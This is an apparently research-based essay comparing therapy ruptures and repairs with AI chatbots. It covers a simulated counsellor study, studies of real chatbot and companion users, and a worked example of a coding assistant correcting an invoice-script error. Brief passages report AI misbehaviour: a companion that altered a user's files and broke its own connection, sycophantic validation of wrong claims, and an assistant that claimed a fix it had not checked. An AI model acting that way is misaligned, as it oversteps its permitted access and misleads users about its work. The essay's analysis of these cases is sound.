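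The simulated client can leave the repairing state only after at least two further turns in which nothing hurts her. In addition, either the counsellor must have dropped or changed the hurtful move, or one of them must have named the problem between them and the counsellor must have treated her differently from how she feared. Warmth, sympathy about her problem and slowing down don't count as addressing the strain, so a kind but generic reply can't repair a major rupture in this simulation. Chai and colleagues chose this rule when designing the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how real clients respond.

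If the counsellor detects a micro rupture, it checks in with the client for one turn. If it detects a major one, it pauses the plan and pursues four repair goals, which are much like Safran and Muran's four stages. The goals are to point out the change in the client, explore what felt difficult, acknowledge the counsellor's own part, and agree with the client on how to continue.

### Laura and the forgotten film

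Chai and colleagues reproduce one complete session. Laura, a 49-year-old daycare worker, forgot to bring a film she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor ever. She secretly fears that a helper who hears about the mistake will try to improve her work instead of helping with her self-criticism.

The counsellor plans to have her rate her performance on a scale between two extremes. It first asks which part of her job she would like to look at, suggesting planning activities as one possibility. She says she doesn't know, maybe planning. The hidden state moves to a micro rupture, but the counsellor doesn't detect it and asks what good enough planning would look like. "I don't know. Never mind," she answers, and adds that she is probably just bad at this.

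This time the counsellor detects a major rupture. It observes that she has stepped back and asks how the exercise felt. She says the conversation had shifted from how hard she is on herself to how she could do her job better. The counsellor agrees that it steered her there and asks how she wants to go on. She asks to return slowly to the day of the film and wants it to check with her before changing direction.

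The counsellor keeps the exercise but rewrites four of its remaining goals. The scale now runs from "forgetting the movie" to "I'm the worst instructor there", and Laura uses it to examine how quickly she jumps from one to the other. Later she agrees to make a brief mental note when she makes that jump at work, as long as the note is about how she judges herself and not about doing the job better.

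The client's objection was sound, and the counsellor changed the work because of it. But at the end of the session, she says the judgment still feels true when she remembers the children's disappointment. The counsellor had repaired the rupture but not yet resolved the problem that brought her to counselling. Therapy researchers measure the two separately because one can happen without the other.

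### What the simulation can test

In 228 simulated sessions, the counsellor detected 57 of 59 major ruptures within two turns (96.6%) and 95 of 117 micro ruptures (81.2%). It raised 29 false alarms in 5,635 turns outside ruptures, about one every eight sessions. Missed micro ruptures can get worse. After the counsellor missed one in Laura's session, its next question made her withdraw completely.

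Chai and colleagues warn that these rates don't apply to real counselling. Their simulated clients show strain through assigned 3RS markers, and the simulator's own rules determine the correct answer. Laura also described her hidden fear almost exactly when the counsellor asked what was wrong. The polite patient who left her thought record blank would more likely have said everything was fine. In ALLY, a counsellor who hears this takes the client at her word and resumes the plan unchanged, although the 3RS lists denial as a marker of withdrawal.

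The counsellor mostly changed how it carried out its plans. Clients asked it 75 times to do something differently or to stop doing it in a certain way, and set limits on the task itself 17 times. The counsellor rewrote 231 goals, but it replaced the technique in only seven sessions and completed the plan in 223 of the 228 sessions. So the program can adapt without abandoning its plan, but these counts don't measure whether the plan suited the client. A counsellor that nearly always keeps its technique could become very good at making clients comfortable with a treatment that is wrong for them.

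GPT-6 Luna, the language model that had generated ALLY's counselling sessions, rated their quality at 4.84 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with at most 3.80 for sessions from five earlier sets of simulated counselling. The model was rating its own sessions, but a judge from another developer also ranked ALLY first. In a test on 100 client profiles, the rating fell from 4.84 to 4.22 without repair and to 4.66 without changes to the plan. Repair therefore contributed more to the rating than changes to the plan did, but the test didn't measure whether clients got better.

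Twenty licensed therapists also rated 20 of the repair episodes, with five therapists per episode. On scales from 1 to 5, the averages ranged from 3.52 for the repair plan to 3.72 for the realism of the client's reaction. These averages are higher than the ratings in Lee and colleagues' study, but the difference doesn't show that longer repairs work better, because the therapists rated appropriateness or plausibility, not effectiveness.

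### Ruptures with real users

Studies of real users rely mostly on interviews, diaries and surveys, so they show what people noticed and remembered. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) followed 26 university students who used Woebot and Wysa, two largely scripted therapy chatbots, for two weeks each. Eighteen described at least a light bond with one of the chatbots. As in therapy, a rupture didn't necessarily end the relationship. One student felt "very disregarded" because Woebot wouldn't let them leave a topic, but still reported a light bond with it.

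Repetition seems to be a common cause of ruptures with chatbots. In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, users of a chatbot named MYLO complained of going in circles, and repetitive or generic questions made them disengage. MYLO doesn't repeat a question within 20 exchanges, but it could still ask about the same thing in different words. South African users in *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* also complained that the chatbot asked questions they had already answered.

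Early problem-solving also appears outside scripted tests. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Wysa offered a grounding exercise when a social worker trying it out told it about being abused. Human therapists can cause ruptures in the same way. *An Integrative Engagement Model of Digital Psychotherapy* describes people whose therapists treated them by text message. One said her therapist kept suggesting things that had already failed and seemed to be working from a script, "like a bot". At such moments, people in the study looked for another therapist, raised the problem or withdrew.

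Only 11% of users surveyed in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reported negative experiences, including feeling misunderstood, sycophancy and wrong information. That may understate how often ruptures happen, because patients in therapy also report far fewer ruptures than observers see. People who had given up on chatbots may also have been less likely to take part.

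Conflict may be more common in closer relationships. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 people in romantic relationships with AI companions had conflicts with them, often because the companion misunderstood their emotions or social situation. After an update, one participant wondered whether her companion was "still himself". Such changes differ from errors. Users' reactions to them depend on whom they blame, and according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), those who blame the company tend to think their companion is still the same underneath. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which warning people before ending an interaction reduced their feelings of loss.

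*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) gives the most detailed accounts of repair, drawn from interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One felt hurt when her companion failed to remember or understand her, although she knew this was an engineering problem. She told it she was hurt, then discussed design changes with it. Another found that her companion had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, so she restricted it to reading files. A third kept correcting a companion that chose the wrong tools. She tried changing the prompts and using fewer tools, but eventually lost patience and began using Claude less and GPT more.

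These women did much of the repair work themselves. In therapy, this would be like asking the patient to retrain the therapist.

### What therapy and AI have in common

Withdrawal is easy to miss both in therapy and in conversations with an AI assistant. A programmer might ask an assistant for a function, see that it is wrong, thank the assistant and write the function herself. The conversation ends politely, and someone counting her messages might even think it succeeded. The assistant's developer has to look for other signs, such as whether she kept the code, just as a therapist does when a patient seems to be agreeing too easily.

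Repeated failure also does similar damage in both settings. A patient who hears the same unhelpful advice a third time and a user who corrects the same mistake a third time both learn that speaking up changes nothing. Another apology is a poor repair because the earlier apologies, which led to no change, added to the damage.

Repairs by therapists and language models may be most alike when they work. Laura's counsellor changed what the exercise was about, and the woman with the damaged files changed what her companion was able to do. Both people had grounds for more trust afterwards because the next step would be different. The therapeutic approach also fits best with calibrated trust in these cases, since changing the task can make another failure less likely or less harmful.

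### Where the comparison fails

Users can check many AI errors against a record, but no record shows whether a therapist sounded cold. A model should therefore check a disputed fact before agreeing with the user. In Lee and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's most common strategy was to validate the user's defensive stance. This is reasonable when the user is hurt, but it could become sycophancy if the user wrongly insists that the Berlin Wall did not fall in 1989.

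A therapist can also cause a rupture by doing something well. According to *From Alliance to Nexus*, therapists sometimes need to challenge patients to promote change, and this can temporarily strain the relationship. Similarly, a language model can anger a user by keeping to a correct answer. Strain caused by an error, such as a false date, has no such benefit. A model therefore has to establish whether its answer was wrong before it tries to repair the relationship.

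A therapist who learns that a patient hates being hurried can also remember it next month, while a chatbot may start its next conversation with no record of the last one. ALLY's counsellor keeps written notes on what the client wants, but only for a single session. Even a saved note may not control what a chatbot does. Of the 12 open-source programs for AI companions and assistants that Feng and colleagues examined, some use code to block messages the user doesn't want, while others rely on a written instruction that the model may not follow. Users can't tell from the conversation which kind they have. But a developer who corrects a model can help all of its users, while what a therapist learns mostly helps her own patients.

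In some therapies, working through a rupture is part of the treatment. *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders* describes a therapist who apologised for an offensive remark, told the patient that her anger was understandable, and asked what it had been like to express it. A patient who fears conflict may learn from this that she can be angry with someone without losing them. Someone who asks a language model for a working spreadsheet isn't asking for that lesson and would probably find it intrusive. Companion chatbots fall in between, because their users come for the relationship.

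Finally, a therapist bears professional responsibility. She can lose her licence for serious misconduct, and she is expected to recognise when treatment isn't working and refer the patient elsewhere. A language model can acknowledge a mistake, but its developer is responsible for it. Lee and colleagues note that the clinicians who wrote the scripts for early therapy chatbots were responsible for what those chatbots said, whereas nobody reviews a language model's reply before the user reads it. Feng and colleagues add that when people see an AI companion's actions as its own choices, they may overlook the developers who set its triggers, prompts and defaults.

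The comparison with therapy is useful for finding out what went wrong and agreeing on a better way to work. It is much less useful as a guide to emotional repair after an ordinary error, and it can't replace checking the facts.

### Strategies that carry over to a factual or coding error

Most of the ten strategies have some use after such an error, though several need narrowing.

| Strategy in therapy | Use after a factual or coding error |
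|---|---|
| Clarify a misunderstanding | Say how the model misread the request, if it did |
| Change the task or goal | Change the method, for example by testing code before calling it fixed |
| Explain the task or the reason for it | Give a cause that the user can check |
| Invite thoughts and feelings | Ask what result she expected or what she needs |
| Acknowledge one's own contribution | Name the mistake, after confirming it |
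| Disclose one's own experience | Leave out, since the model's account of its inner state may be untrue |
| Link to a pattern between the two | Look for the same mistake in earlier work |
| Link to her other relationships | Leave out |
| Validate a defensive stance | Accept the objection only if it is sound |
| Redirect to the work | Continue once the cause is clear |

Suppose a bookkeeper has asked a coding assistant for a script that adds up her March invoices. It gives $17,400, but her accounts show $18,640. The assistant changes how the script rounds numbers and tells her the problem is solved. She runs it again, gets $17,400 and writes that it is still wrong, although the assistant said it had fixed it. After finding the cause and running the corrected script, the assistant could reply:

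> The total was still wrong, and I shouldn't have told you it was fixed. I changed the rounding without checking whether it explained the difference. The script stopped at the start of 31 March, so it left out the three invoices you issued that day, which add up to the missing $1,240. I've moved the cut-off to the start of 1 April, and the total is now $18,640. I've also made the script stop with a warning if its total doesn't match your accounts. The February script also leaves out the last day of the month, so I'd hold off on using its total until that's fixed. Shall I correct it the same way?

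The assistant acknowledges two mistakes, the faulty cut-off and the claim to have fixed it. The second probably damaged her trust more, because it gave her a reason to doubt the assistant's word as well as its code. The explanation is specific enough that she can check it by adding up the three invoices herself. The warning changes how the work is done, and it is part of the script, so it doesn't depend on the assistant remembering this conversation. The final question lets her decide what to do next.

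The reply gives her good reason to trust the March total more and the February total less, whereas a general apology would have given her no reason to treat them differently. It includes no guess that she is upset and no promise that the error won't happen again.

The same words would be a bad reply if the assistant had written them before checking. The script might be correct, and the difference might come from a $1,240 invoice that she entered twice in her accounts. In that case, the assistant should say that it understands why the difference looked like its error, show her the two identical entries, and leave the script unchanged.
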